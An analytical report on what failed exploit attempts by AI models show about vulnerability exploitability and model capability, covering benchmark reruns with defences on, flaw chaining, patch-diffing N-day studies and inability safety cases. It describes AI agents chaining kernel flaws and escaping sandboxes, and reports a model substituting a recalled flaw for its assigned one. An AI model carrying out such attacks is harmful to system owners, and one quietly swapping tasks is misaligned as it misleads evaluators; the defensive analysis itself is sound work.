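Wang and colleagues reran every ExploitGym task that a model had solved with the defences off, this time with them on. Ordinary programs now had canaries and address randomisation. V8 had address randomisation and its heap sandbox. The Linux kernel had address randomisation and restrictions on user namespaces, a feature that can give ordinary programs extra powers inside the kernel. The table shows how many flaws each model exploited both times.

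| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 12 | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 | 3 of 27 | 8 of 22 | 21 of 120 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 54 (6%) |
| Four other models | 0 of 30 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 38 |

With the same defences on, Mythos Preview lost 71% of its successes, GPT-5.5 lost 82%, GPT-5.4 lost 94%, and the remaining models lost all of theirs. Harder flaws do not explain the weaker models' larger losses, because Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 had also exploited 57 of the 61 flaws that the other five models exploited. The protection a defence gives therefore depends on the attacker. If a team tests with a weak model and reports that "randomisation stops this", its result depends as much on the model as on the randomisation.

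The models' ranking also changes with the target. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 successes and GPT-5.5 kept 11%, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. On the kernel, GPT-5.5 kept 36% and Mythos Preview 25%, but with so few cases this difference may be due to chance.

Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws with the defences off and 45 of those with the defences on. If a team's flaw is one of the 157, the chance that Mythos Preview can also exploit it with the defences on is about 29%. Suppose the team runs GPT-5.4 against the protected system and the defences stop it. GPT-5.4 succeeded on only three flaws with the defences on, so even if all three were among Mythos Preview's 45, ruling them out leaves 42 of 154, or 27%. The failed attempt barely changes the team's estimate of the danger from a stronger attacker.

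#### How much of the drop is due to the defences

Wang and colleagues reran only the tasks that models had already solved, so they would have missed any flaw that a model failed to exploit at first but could have exploited on another try with the defences on. The number of surviving exploits is therefore a minimum. They also switched on all of each target's defences at once, so the counts don't show which defence stopped an attempt.

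Rerunning only solved tasks also makes the defences look stronger than they are, because some first successes are lucky and a second run may fail with nothing changed. In a separate experiment, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks. On average, it exploited 11.7% of the tasks in one run, 20% in at least one of two runs, and 25% in at least one of three. These averages are possible only if Codex exploited three tasks once, two tasks twice, and the other 15 never. So when one run on a task had succeeded, another run on the same task succeeded only 4 times out of 14, or 29%.

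Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 tasks that Codex had exploited in the main experiment, rebuilt the programs with canaries, randomised addresses and other standard protections, and found that Codex could exploit only 2. If Codex repeats its successes 29% of the time, it would have exploited only about 6 of the 20 again without any protections. The protections may therefore explain only the drop from 6 to 2, and chance the drop from 20 to 6. The sample is tiny, and Wijayadi and colleagues warn that the difference between the two experiments includes variation between runs and failures to deliver the attack to the service. On five of the 20 tasks, Codex also failed to produce an input that triggered the original flaw, which these protections are not designed to prevent.

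The same caution applies to ExploitGym. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically repeated a success in two runs out of three. At that rate, about 105 of its 157 ExploitGym successes would have worked again in an unchanged rerun, and the 45 exploits that worked with the defences on would be 43% of that number. A less consistent model loses more successes in any rerun, which may explain part of the gap between models. It can't explain the whole gap, because even at Codex's repeat rate the four weakest models would have repeated about 11 of their 38 successes without defences, and they repeated none with them.

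These figures date from spring 2026. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym for the newer Astra, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in the original test. A total like this doesn't show how many of the exploits would still work with the defences on.

### Chaining

A flaw that a defence makes harmless on its own can become exploitable when combined with a second flaw. For example, an attacker who can write to memory but doesn't know the randomised addresses can learn them from a memory leak. A team that tests the two flaws separately will see both attempts fail and may downgrade both flaws, even though an attacker could use them together to take control of the machine.

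Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview chained flaws in the Linux kernel. One published example starts with a flaw that lets an ordinary program read kernel memory one byte at a time. Reading alone can't give the program administrator rights, so Mythos Preview also used a separate flaw in the code that schedules network traffic. That flaw makes the kernel follow an address from memory it has already released. The attacker has to supply an address that leads somewhere useful, and the first flaw had revealed one. The exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. These flaws were old and already patched. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a chain of kernel flaws that Mythos Preview had found itself, which let an attacker go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. The maintainers have since patched those too.

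Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel flaws and had it choose the 40 it rated as potentially exploitable. They then asked it to exploit each one, using other flaws where necessary, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. The permission to use other flaws mattered, because an agent limited to the flaw it was assigned is a weaker attacker than one that can use anything it finds. If a team's tool has that limit, its failure doesn't rule out an exploit that chains the flaw with others.

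Chaining also links findings that look separate in a backlog. Suppose a team has downgraded ten memory-write flaws because of address randomisation, and has also given low priority to four flaws that leak addresses. An attacker could pair any leak with any write flaw, which gives 40 combinations. Fixing the four leaks would break all of them, so the leaks may deserve attention before any of the ten write flaws. But if someone discovers a fifth leak next month, all ten downgrades lose their justification at once. The ten findings are therefore much riskier together than ten unrelated low risks. A scanner may never report the leak that connects them, because some leaks, like the address that Linux reveals, are intended behaviour.

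Sandboxes create the same problem. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra ran its own code inside the JavaScript engine of a common browser, in a test with the browser's content sandbox switched off. In an ordinary installation, the attacker would also have to escape the sandbox. That is a real obstacle, but Carlini and colleagues combined a browser exploit with a sandbox escape and a further flaw in the operating system. The resulting web page could write to the system's kernel as soon as a victim visited it.

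### Where the defences held

Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but that the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans of the code. This is better evidence for the defences than most failures, because the model was strong and had many flaws to work with.

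The same model succeeded against the same kernel when it started from an ordinary account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues don't analyse the difference, but a program already running on the machine can make many more kinds of request to the kernel and see more of the results. A downgrade based on the failed network attempts should apply only to attackers on the network, and a server that lets strangers run programs needs a separate assessment.

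Mythos Preview also failed to write a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' systems apart on a shared computer. The flaw lets one customer's system write outside its allotted memory on the host. Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker could easily use it to crash the host and might be able to use it as part of an exploit chain. So even if the team accepts that nobody can take control through this flaw, an attacker could still use it to shut down a shared machine. Canaries can leave a similar problem because they work by stopping the program.

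Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware and saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them to escape its sandbox and run commands on the computer. It says the model also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI was assessing its own model and has not published the exploits, so outsiders can't yet check these claims. The two accounts are compatible, since the targets and the help available to the model probably differed. Irregular's result shows only that Astra failed on the targets Irregular tested, not that hardening is enough to stop it.

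### What a mitigation-based downgrade has to show

These cases suggest four conditions for lowering a finding's priority because a defence blocked the attack.

1. The defence is on in every affected system.
2. It covers what this flaw lets an attacker do.
3. Nobody knows a way around it.
4. The finding reopens if any of this changes.

To meet the first condition, the team has to inspect the software it actually runs, since a general policy of using canaries would not have revealed the unprotected function in FreeBSD. It also has to find every place where the flawed code runs. Cheng and colleagues list Chrome, the server software Node.js, and desktop applications such as Slack among the products that contain V8. Chrome's outer sandbox is part of the browser, so it does not protect a server that uses the same engine. The team has to check permissions on each machine too. Ordinary users may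 be unable to reach a kernel flaw because they lack a network permission, but on a machine that allows user namespaces, an ordinary program may be able to obtain similar powers.

The second condition requires knowing what the flaw can do, and a scanner's label is an unreliable guide to that. Carlini and colleagues describe a Linux flaw that an automated tool had labeled an illegal read because the tool reports only the first illegal access. The code then wrote to the same place, and Mythos Preview used that write to gain full control. Wijayadi and colleagues report a similar case in the encryption program GnuPG, where Claude Opus 5 turned a flaw that the testing tool had labeled a read into a controllable write.

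The defence must also protect the data that the attacker can reach. In the two hardened programs that Codex still exploited, it altered data that the canaries and other protections did not guard. A canary is a good reason to downgrade an overflow that has to pass through it, but not a flaw that corrupts memory elsewhere.

For the third condition, the team needs to search published research as well as its own list of findings. The agents in ExploitGym that escaped V8's sandbox used methods that researchers had already described publicly. The team's own list matters because an unfixed leak in the same program is a way around randomisation, even if its ticket is marked "low". The team can also have the strongest model it can access attack the defence. Since Anthropic widened its access programme on 6 October 2026, qualifying security professionals can use its most capable models, including Mythos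 5.1, with fewer blocks on this kind of work.

The fourth condition is the easiest to forget, because the ticket doesn't change when the defence does. The ticket should name the defence, the software version and settings, the attacker's starting position, and the tool that failed. Then, when someone reports a new leak, the team can search for every finding that relies on, say, address randomisation. The team should run the same kind of search when someone changes a compiler setting, turns off a sandbox to fix a compatibility problem, or installs a server without the usual hardening. If the team can't detect such changes, it should give the finding the priority it would have without the defence.

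## Skilled attackers, later models and how long a negative result lasts

A more skilled attacker or a later tool may succeed where others failed. To interpret a failed attempt, a team therefore has to know who or what made it, and when. This applied to human attempts long before AI agents existed. Experts have declared famous flaws unexploitable, and outsiders have then exploited them within days.

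### Expert verdicts that outsiders overturned

On 17 June 2002, the company Internet Security Systems (ISS) announced a flaw in Apache, the program that then ran more than 63% of active websites. Browsers can send data to a web server in pieces called chunks, and Apache misjudged the size of some chunks, so an attacker could make it write past the space reserved for the data. According to ISS's *Remote Compromise Vulnerability in Apache HTTP Server* (2002), the flaw was exploitable on Windows but unlikely to be exploitable on most Unix systems, even though Apache used the same source code on both.

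The Apache Software Foundation (2002), which maintains the program, gave a reason the same day. It wrote that on 32-bit Unix systems the overflow would make the process access forbidden memory and crash, but that on 64-bit systems an attacker could control the overflow and could probably run code.

That verdict lasted two days. On 19 June, the group Gobbles Security released an exploit for Apache on OpenBSD, a Unix system. The group addressed *Remote Apache 1.3.x Exploit* (Gobbles, 2002) to the "experts" who had argued that such an attack would not work on PC processors, and added that even novices could run the exploit. The next day, the Apache Software Foundation (2002) withdrew its statement about 32-bit systems, explaining that quirks in some of them made the flaw exploitable.

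The group soon published a second exploit. Dyck (2002), in *A Bad, Bad Situation*, reports that the group mentioned two months of research in the source code and claimed that the attack also worked against Solaris and Linux. If the research did take two months, the group was working on the flaw well before ISS announced it. The experts were right that malformed requests usually crashed the process, but they didn't know about the exceptions and couldn't have known that someone else did.

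In April 2014, the internet company Cloudflare tested a flaw much more thoroughly and still reached the wrong conclusion. The flaw was Heartbleed, the OpenSSL bug mentioned earlier, which let an attacker read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time. Cloudflare wanted to know whether that memory could include the server's private key, the secret that proves a website's identity. If it could, every affected site would have to replace its certificates.

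Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) describes how engineers modified a web server to print the memory location of every incoming request. The key was always lower in memory than the requests, and Heartbleed reads only upwards, so the attack should never have reached the key. The engineers also attacked the server repeatedly and searched gigabytes of replies without finding the key. They concluded that stealing it from most servers of this type was "at least extremely hard and, likely, impossible".

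Cloudflare then put a vulnerable server online and invited the public to try. Two people had the key about nine hours later. Sullivan reports in *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge* that the software engineer Fedor Indutny sent at least 2.5 million requests, while Ilkka Mattila of Finland's national cyber security centre sent about 100,000. The server's replies to Mattila can't have totalled more than about 6.6 gigabytes, so he may have searched no more data than Cloudflare had.

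The engineers probably failed to extract the key because they had tested a quiet server on a local machine, while the public attacked a busy one. Cloudflare's *The Heartbleed Aftermath* explains that a server handling encrypted traffic leaves values from its calculations, including pieces of the key, in memory that Heartbleed can read. This is more likely on a busier server. The engineers' analysis of where the key was stored was correct, but it did not cover the fragments left elsewhere.

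Cloudflare handled its uncertainty well. Its engineers wrote that their failure did not mean the theft was impossible, and they began replacing their customers' keys before the challenge ended.

#### How often low ratings are wrong

People remember cases like these because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often such verdicts fail. *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives that rate for one large group of flaws. Its data came from syzbot, a service that continuously feeds the Linux kernel unusual inputs and publishes the errors it triggers. More than two new reports appeared each day and each fix took 51 days on average, so developers had to choose which reports to handle first.

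Syzbot stops at the first error it detects and names the report after that error. An illegal read looks less serious than an illegal write, and a warning looks less serious than either. Zou and colleagues took 1,170 reports that seemed low-risk and looked for worse effects of the same flaws. They let the kernel continue past the first error, varied the original input, and used program analysis to find which further operations an attacker could reach. They called a flaw high-risk if it let an attacker corrupt memory, release memory wrongly or influence which code the kernel runs next.

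They found such effects in 183 of the 1,170 (16%), and 173 of the 183 allowed some kind of illegal write. Reports that began as an illegal read were high-risk far more often (137 of 287, or 48%) than the others (46 of 883, or 5%). A team that gives all "read" errors low priority would therefore be wrong about nearly half of those 287 reports.

A high-risk rating did not mean that Zou and colleagues had exploited the flaw. They did not try to defeat the kernel's defences, and wrote only three demonstrations that took over the kernel's flow of control. Their tool also missed some effects of nine of the 83 flaws they inspected by hand. Extending its last stage from 4 hours to 16 completed the list of effects for three of the nine. All nine were already rated high-risk, so the missing effects did not change any ratings.

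A wrong label can leave users exposed to attack. Syzbot reported a flaw that could give an attacker full control of most Android phones, and the Linux developers fixed it within 52 days. Because nobody had recognised how serious it was, the fix took over a year to reach Android's own kernels. Google registered the flaw as a vulnerability only after someone caught attackers using it.

### Microsoft's Exploitability Index

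Microsoft publishes its own estimate of exploitability for each flaw in its monthly security updates. Microsoft gives each flaw one of four ratings:

| Rating | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exploitation detected | Microsoft knows of an attack that used the flaw |
| 1 | Exploitation more likely | An attacker could exploit it consistently, and attackers have used flaws of this type before |
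| 2 | Exploitation less likely | An exploit is possible but would take expertise or careful timing, or would work inconsistently |
| 3 | Exploitation unlikely | A working exploit is unlikely to appear in real attacks |

The ratings reflect both how hard it is to build a reliable exploit and, based on recent trends in attacker behavior, how likely attackers are to try. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that the flaw is unexploitable.

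Microsoft introduced its Exploitability Index in October 2008 with three ratings, "Consistent Exploit Code Likely", "Inconsistent Exploit Code Likely" and "Functioning Exploit Code Unlikely". Microsoft used them to make predictions about the first 30 days after a patch. In *One Month Analysis*, a review of the first batch, Microsoft manager Reavey (2008) explains that the main aim was to avoid rating a flaw too low. The four flaws with the lowest ratings had no working public exploit after a month.

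ITBusiness.ca (2009) reports a larger check, based on Microsoft's own figures for the first half of 2009. Attackers or researchers publicly exploited 11 of the 41 flaws rated 1 (27%) within 30 days, which critics called worse than a coin toss. But a team that wants to postpone a patch needs to know how often the lower-risk ratings, 2 and 3, were wrong. None of the 46 flaws with those ratings had a public exploit within 30 days, so by the rule of three, the true rate of such errors was probably below about 7%.

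These figures support the index as a guide for the first month, against the attackers of 2009. They don't include exploits that attackers kept secret or anything after day 30. Microsoft corrects ratings during the first month but not afterwards, because by then most customers have decided what to install first. An old rating of "unlikely" therefore records what Microsoft thought in the month of the patch, and a team that finds the patch missing a year later shouldn't rely on it.

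Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) are more critical. In *Expected Exploitability*, they include the index among expert ratings they describe as often inaccurate. Experts usually assign these ratings before a flaw becomes public, using only its technical details, so the ratings miss what people learn later. In one of the paper's examples, an exploitable flaw in Internet Explorer scored lower than 91% of vulnerabilities on a different rating, the part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit.

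### Anthropic's study of N-days

AI models raise a new problem for ratings based on how hard it is for people to write an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could turn patches into attacks. An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public and patched but still present on systems that haven't updated. Attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

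#### Windows

The researchers chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each could let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. Windows is closed-source, so the models received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the old and new compiled programs, a reconstruction of the code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short public description. They could test their attacks from a low-privilege account on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version.

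Each model had three runs per flaw. The researchers counted the flaws for which a model could produce a proof of concept that crashed the machine, and those for which it could build a complete attack, from an ordinary account to SYSTEM, the account with full control. They verified successes by recompiling the submitted code and running it on a fresh machine. A second AI agent read the record of the run to check that the attack used the assigned flaw and involved no cheating.

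Claude Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of the 21 flaws. The first proof of concept took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours and about $2,200 in total. Mythos Preview also built complete attacks for eight flaws for $15,700, about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest public model in the test, crashed the machine with 15 flaws but didn't complete any attacks. In several runs it could read and write memory at any address and had found a leak that defeated address randomisation, but it couldn't combine these to take full control.

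#### The flaws that Microsoft rated low

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of the 14, and a complete attack for one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues conclude that Microsoft's index is calibrated to human researchers and may have to change as models like Mythos Preview spread.

The 13 crashes are weak evidence against the ratings. Microsoft's definitions distinguish triggering a flaw from exploiting it, so a flaw rated 2 or 3 may still be easy to trigger. Mythos Preview triggered a larger share of the low-rated flaws (13 of 14) than of the others (5 of 7), so the ratings did not predict how hard a flaw was to trigger.

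The complete attack is better evidence, because it is the difficult step the ratings are supposed to predict. But one success against a low-rated flaw would be compatible with a good index. Only seven of the 21 flaws had higher ratings, so if the eight attacks used eight different flaws, at least one of those flaws had to be low-rated. The ratings might have sorted the flaws almost perfectly, with attacks on all seven higher-rated flaws and one of the other 14, or they might have sorted them badly. We can't tell which, because Xiao and colleagues don't report how many of the other seven attacks used flaws rated "Less Likely".

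The attack on the "Unlikely" flaw shows that a low rating does not put a flaw out of reach. The rating is a prediction about real attacks, so this laboratory attack does not refute it, and other attackers may still prefer easier targets. However, Microsoft's reasoning depends partly on the cost of writing an exploit, and many more attackers can afford $2,000 than weeks of an expert's time.

#### Firefox

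The other half of the study used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The models received the source code changes and builds from before and after each fix, but not the test Firefox's developers wrote for it. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox experiment, the target was the engine on its own, without the browser's sandbox. Each run had a limit of three million tokens.

| Result | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
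|---|---|---|
| Triggered a Firefox flaw, of 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Ran code through a Firefox flaw, of 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Triggered a Windows flaw, of 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Gained full control of Windows, of 21 | 8 | 0 |

The two models are about equally able to trigger flaws, but one is much better at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced one Firefox exploit, and the other models tested produced none.

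Opus 4.8, the best public model, failed on all 21 Windows flaws, but Mythos Preview exploited eight of them, so at least 38% of those failures were on exploitable flaws. In Firefox, Opus 4.8 failed on 16 flaws, and Mythos Preview exploited at least six of them, which again gives at least 38%. The true shares could be higher, because nobody knows whether the remaining flaws are exploitable.

To test reliability, Xiao and colleagues then gave three models 50 runs at triggering each Firefox flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 runs on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one. By the rule of three, Mythos Preview's failure rate on each of those seven is probably below 6%, so a single failure on a similar flaw would be some evidence that the flaw can't be triggered. The other two models each failed at least once on 17 of the 18 flaws, so a single failure by either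 is weaker evidence. The test measured only crashes, and the models are probably less reliable at writing exploits, which are harder to produce.

Anthropic produced the counts itself, for its own models. It ran the public models with their safety filters off, so a person with an ordinary account would do worse. The samples are small, and both arms start from a patch, which shows an attacker where to look. The results therefore apply best to flaws that have a public fix.

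### Do attackers fail where defenders fail?

A defender could reply that attackers use the same commercial models, open models and public scanners. If the defender's agent can't exploit a flaw, then the attackers' agents probably can't either, and it doesn't matter whether an expert could.

This argument has some merit. Most attackers are not experts, and a company may have an advantage over them because it can give its agent the source code and configuration of its own software. AXE exploited three times as many flaws with the source code and a report of the weakness as without them. If an agent with this help fails, an outsider running the same agent against the company's private software would probably fail too.

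A failed automated attempt predicts failure only for attackers who imitate the defender, and even for them the prediction has gaps. One gap is luck. Suppose a tool exploits a certain flaw in one run out of ten. A defender who runs it once will probably fail, but if 20 attackers each run it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. The defender's failure is a good predictor of what will happen to any one of those attackers, but not of whether all 20 will fail.

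Imitators also don't need to write exploits themselves. Gobbles designed its Apache exploit so that people with little skill could run it, and publishing it let them do what only Gobbles could do before. Suciu and colleagues describe a Windows flaw from 2018 for which a public proof of concept led to real attacks within two days. An imitator's ability therefore depends on the best exploit that anyone has published, which may be far beyond what the defender's tool could produce.

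Patches also help attackers. A defender often tests a finding before a fix exists, but once the fix is out, an attacker can compare the patched and unpatched versions, as the models did in Anthropic's study. With that extra information, even the same agent may succeed where it failed before.

The argument doesn't apply to skilled attackers, who can use the same AI agent and take over where it gets stuck. This matters most for runs that stall close to a working exploit. On Windows, Opus 4.8 had primitives and a leaked address when it stopped, and an expert could start from there. Cloudflare's engineers were experts and had more than a week to work on the problem, but outsiders still found what they had missed.

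A failed attempt is also weak evidence about what attackers with better models can do. In spring 2026, ExploitBench found a wide gap in exploitation ability between public models and one that Anthropic had restricted. Such restrictions protect a defender only until someone hostile gets access or a competitor sells a similar model with weaker controls.

Some attackers can keep a list of systems that run a flawed program and try to exploit them again with each new model. A defender who tested once and closed the ticket is then relying on a result from an older tool than the attacker's.

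The same-tools argument is therefore most useful for a flaw in private software with no public exploit or patch, when the main concern is unskilled attackers over the next few weeks. Almost none of the conditions hold for a publicly known flaw in popular software.

### How long a negative result lasts

Suciu and colleagues treat exploitability as something that changes over time. Their method estimates the chance that someone will develop a working exploit, and updates the estimate as technical articles, proofs of concept and online discussions appear. They tested it on 103,137 vulnerabilities. Of the flaws it flagged one month after disclosure, 86% had a working exploit at some point in the data, compared with 49% for earlier methods. The estimates came close to their best within 10 days of disclosure.

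A flaw labelled "not exploitable" because no exploit was known when the data was collected may have one a month later, or may already have one that its owner keeps secret. Suciu and colleagues call this label noise. It affects only negative labels, because a working exploit remains proof that the flaw was exploitable. A record of a failed attempt is also a negative label, so it becomes weaker evidence as it ages.

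#### When new information arrives

A published exploit, a newly discovered leak that defeats a mitigation, or a patch can immediately make a negative result out of date. Attackers used to need a long time to turn a patch into an exploit. Xiao and colleagues cite the 2017 WannaCry attack, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

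Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes Firefox fixes in the source code before it releases the repaired browser, and the median gap for these 18 flaws was 19 days. On Windows, Xiao and colleagues estimate that the model would have finished all eight attacks before any device received the patch through Microsoft's managed update service. That service takes about a week to offer an update to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11.

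If a team tried and failed to exploit a flaw before it was patched, it should treat that result as expired once the patch is public, at least against attackers with a model as strong as the one in the study. We can't tell from the study how long weaker attackers would take.

#### When better models arrive

Even without new information about the flaw, a failed attempt becomes weaker evidence as models improve. Anthropic's Firefox test gives a rough rate. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, triggered 2 of the 18 flaws. By early June 2026, Opus 4.8 had triggered 11, including at least nine of the 16 that Opus 4.5 had failed to trigger. More than half of the older model's failures were overturned in about six and a half months. The test counted crashes rather than exploits, and the set is small.

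Few people could use Mythos Preview in April. In September, GPT-6 Astra's reported score for full exploits on ExploitGym was more than twice what Mythos Preview had achieved in the original test. The two tests may have had different budgets, but within about five months a competitor seems to have passed the model that had succeeded on 38% of the tasks Opus 4.8 failed.

Both comparisons suggest that the best public model's failure to exploit a memory-corruption flaw remains useful evidence for roughly four to six months. That period would be shorter for a weaker model and longer for a flaw that needs much more work than any current model can do.

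To estimate how much that last factor matters, suppose that the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. Suppose also that the best open models, which anyone can run without a provider's filters, trail the best closed ones by six months. A team should replace both assumptions with current measurements. The table gives the time until a model can do the work the flaw requires, assuming the best closed model has just failed.

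| Work needed, compared with what the failed model can do | Best closed model succeeds after | Best open model succeeds after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 4 months | 10 months |
| 8 times as much | 12 months | 18 months |
| 32 times as much | 20 months | 26 months |

Each row follows from the number of doublings. Eight times as much work takes three doublings, or 12 months, and the open model gets there six months later.

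If the team tested with an open model instead, and the flaw needs twice the work that model can do, open models would take four months to become able to exploit it. The best closed model is six months ahead, so it could have exploited the flaw two months before the test, and the negative result was already out of date for attackers with access to that model.

If the tokens a model needs grow in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, as AISI found, an attacker might exploit a flaw that takes eight times the work by spending about eight times as much, instead of waiting a year for a better model. This doesn't help with a model that soon stops benefiting from a larger budget, as Opus 4.6 did in ExploitGym.

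Models also improve in jumps. GPT-6 Astra did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's easy targets that many of Sol's failures stopped being good evidence that a vulnerability was not exploitable the day Astra became available. A team that retests after each major release could catch such a jump months earlier than one that retests on a fixed schedule.

Nobody can know directly how much more work an exploit needs, but the record of a failed run can help estimate it. When Opus 4.8 stalled on Windows, it already had the primitives and the leaked address, so the remaining work was probably small, and a stronger model that already existed could do it. A run that never triggered the flaw provides no basis for such an estimate. It may be years before any model can exploit the flaw, or the agent may have misread the report, in which case the same model could succeed on its next attempt.

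## From a failed exploit to a claim about the model

When an AI model fails to exploit a flaw, a defender may conclude that the flaw can't be exploited. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities run similar experiments but tend to conclude that the model can't write such an exploit. A failed run is some evidence for both conclusions, but either one alone would explain the failure.

### Safe flaw or weak model

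In this section, a model is "able" if it would probably exploit a flaw of this type, provided the flaw is exploitable. A run can then occur in four situations, since the model may or may not be able and the flaw may or may not be exploitable.

| | The model is able | The model is not able |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is exploitable | Probably a working exploit | Failure |
| The flaw is not exploitable | Failure | Failure |

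A working exploit shows both that the vulnerability is exploitable and that the model is able to exploit it. A failure leaves open the other three combinations of exploitability and ability, and it doesn't quite rule out this one, because an able model sometimes fails by bad luck.

Suppose a team thinks a flaw has a 50% chance of being exploitable, and that its model is equally likely to be strong (exploiting 80% of exploitable flaws like this one) or weak (exploiting 10%). If the model fails to exploit the flaw, the chance that the flaw is exploitable falls only to 35%, and the chance that the model is weak rises only to 61%. If someone then publishes an exploit, the chance that the model is weak rises to 82%. If the team instead learns from other tests that the model is strong, the chance that the flaw is exploitable falls to 17%. The failure is more informative about either question once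 the team has independently answered the other.

This ambiguity affects benchmark scores too. Wang and colleagues concede that ExploitGym may contain flaws that nobody can exploit. Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17.5% of the whole set but 66% of the 239 flaws that at least one run has exploited, and its true success rate on exploitable flaws lies between those figures. Reading 17.5% as a measure of the model's skill assumes that every flaw in the set is exploitable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar problem with a test of AI research skills. A review found that models could not have solved some of the tasks under the test conditions, which made the results harder to interpret.

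A known exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, so a model's failure to exploit it reflects the model or the test conditions. Some of ExploitGym's Linux flaws come from kernelCTF, whose entries include a working exploit. Others come from syzbot with only a program that triggers the error, so a failure on those could also mean that the flaw isn't exploitable. However, a model may have seen a known exploit in training. Wang and colleagues point out that the lack of complete solutions for many of their tasks reduces this risk. A benchmark designer therefore has to trade certainty that a task is possible against certainty that the model hasn't memorised the answer.

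A stronger model's success also shows that a flaw is exploitable, if the model used that flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which suggests that the V8 flaws that public models failed to exploit in the spring were exploitable. But OpenAI describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and achieved code execution through a different, published flaw that it recalled. At least one of the 41 flaws may therefore still be unexploitable. OpenAI does not report how often Astra substituted another flaw.

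### The inability argument

Evaluators turn failures into a formal claim about a model by writing a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases were formally introduced in Britain in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For AI, the simplest kind is the inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

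*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works this out for cyberattacks. The developer first lists ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical person who isn't a security expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer has to test at least the scenarios that demand the least skill. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.

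A developer can't test a model on a real power grid, so it uses hacking competition challenges instead, one set for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. It uses real people's scores as the pass mark. If a non-expert working with the model still scores below an apprentice, the developer can claim that the model doesn't raise non-experts to apprentice level. The developer may also let the model work alone, because a skilled attacker could build an agent that does better than a person typing questions.

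The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the model could cause serious harm through cyberattacks, it could help with at least one of the simple attacks on the developer's list.
2. If it could help with one of those attacks, it would pass the test tasks.
3. It failed the test tasks, even with the best help that the attackers in question could give it.
4. Nothing that happens after the test will make it more capable.
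5. So the model can't cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

#### Objections to the premises

The list of attacks may be incomplete. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can't test for a kind of attack nobody has foreseen, and that governments keep some known methods secret. They propose watching for new attacks after release, but concede that harm could occur before anyone can respond.

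Starting from the simplest attacks is also a problem, because tasks that people expect to be easy are not always easier for a model. Irregular sorts its FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard challenges, slightly above its rates on the easy and medium ones, and Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges but only 30% of the medium ones. Chance may explain the small differences, and Irregular may have misjudged some challenges. But a developer who picks the simplest attacks is making the same kind of prediction, and Sol's results give little reason to trust it.

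The test tasks may be poor substitutes for real attacks. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on, and that scoring skills separately can miss what a model achieves by combining them. The pass mark is also uncertain, because volunteers in a study don't have a real attacker's motives or constraints. Still, testing people helps interpret failed exploits, because if an apprentice has solved a task, the model's failure can't be due to an unexploitable flaw.

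The evaluators may not have elicited the model's best performance. Because the whole argument depends on the model's failure, a large elicitation gap is enough to invalidate it.

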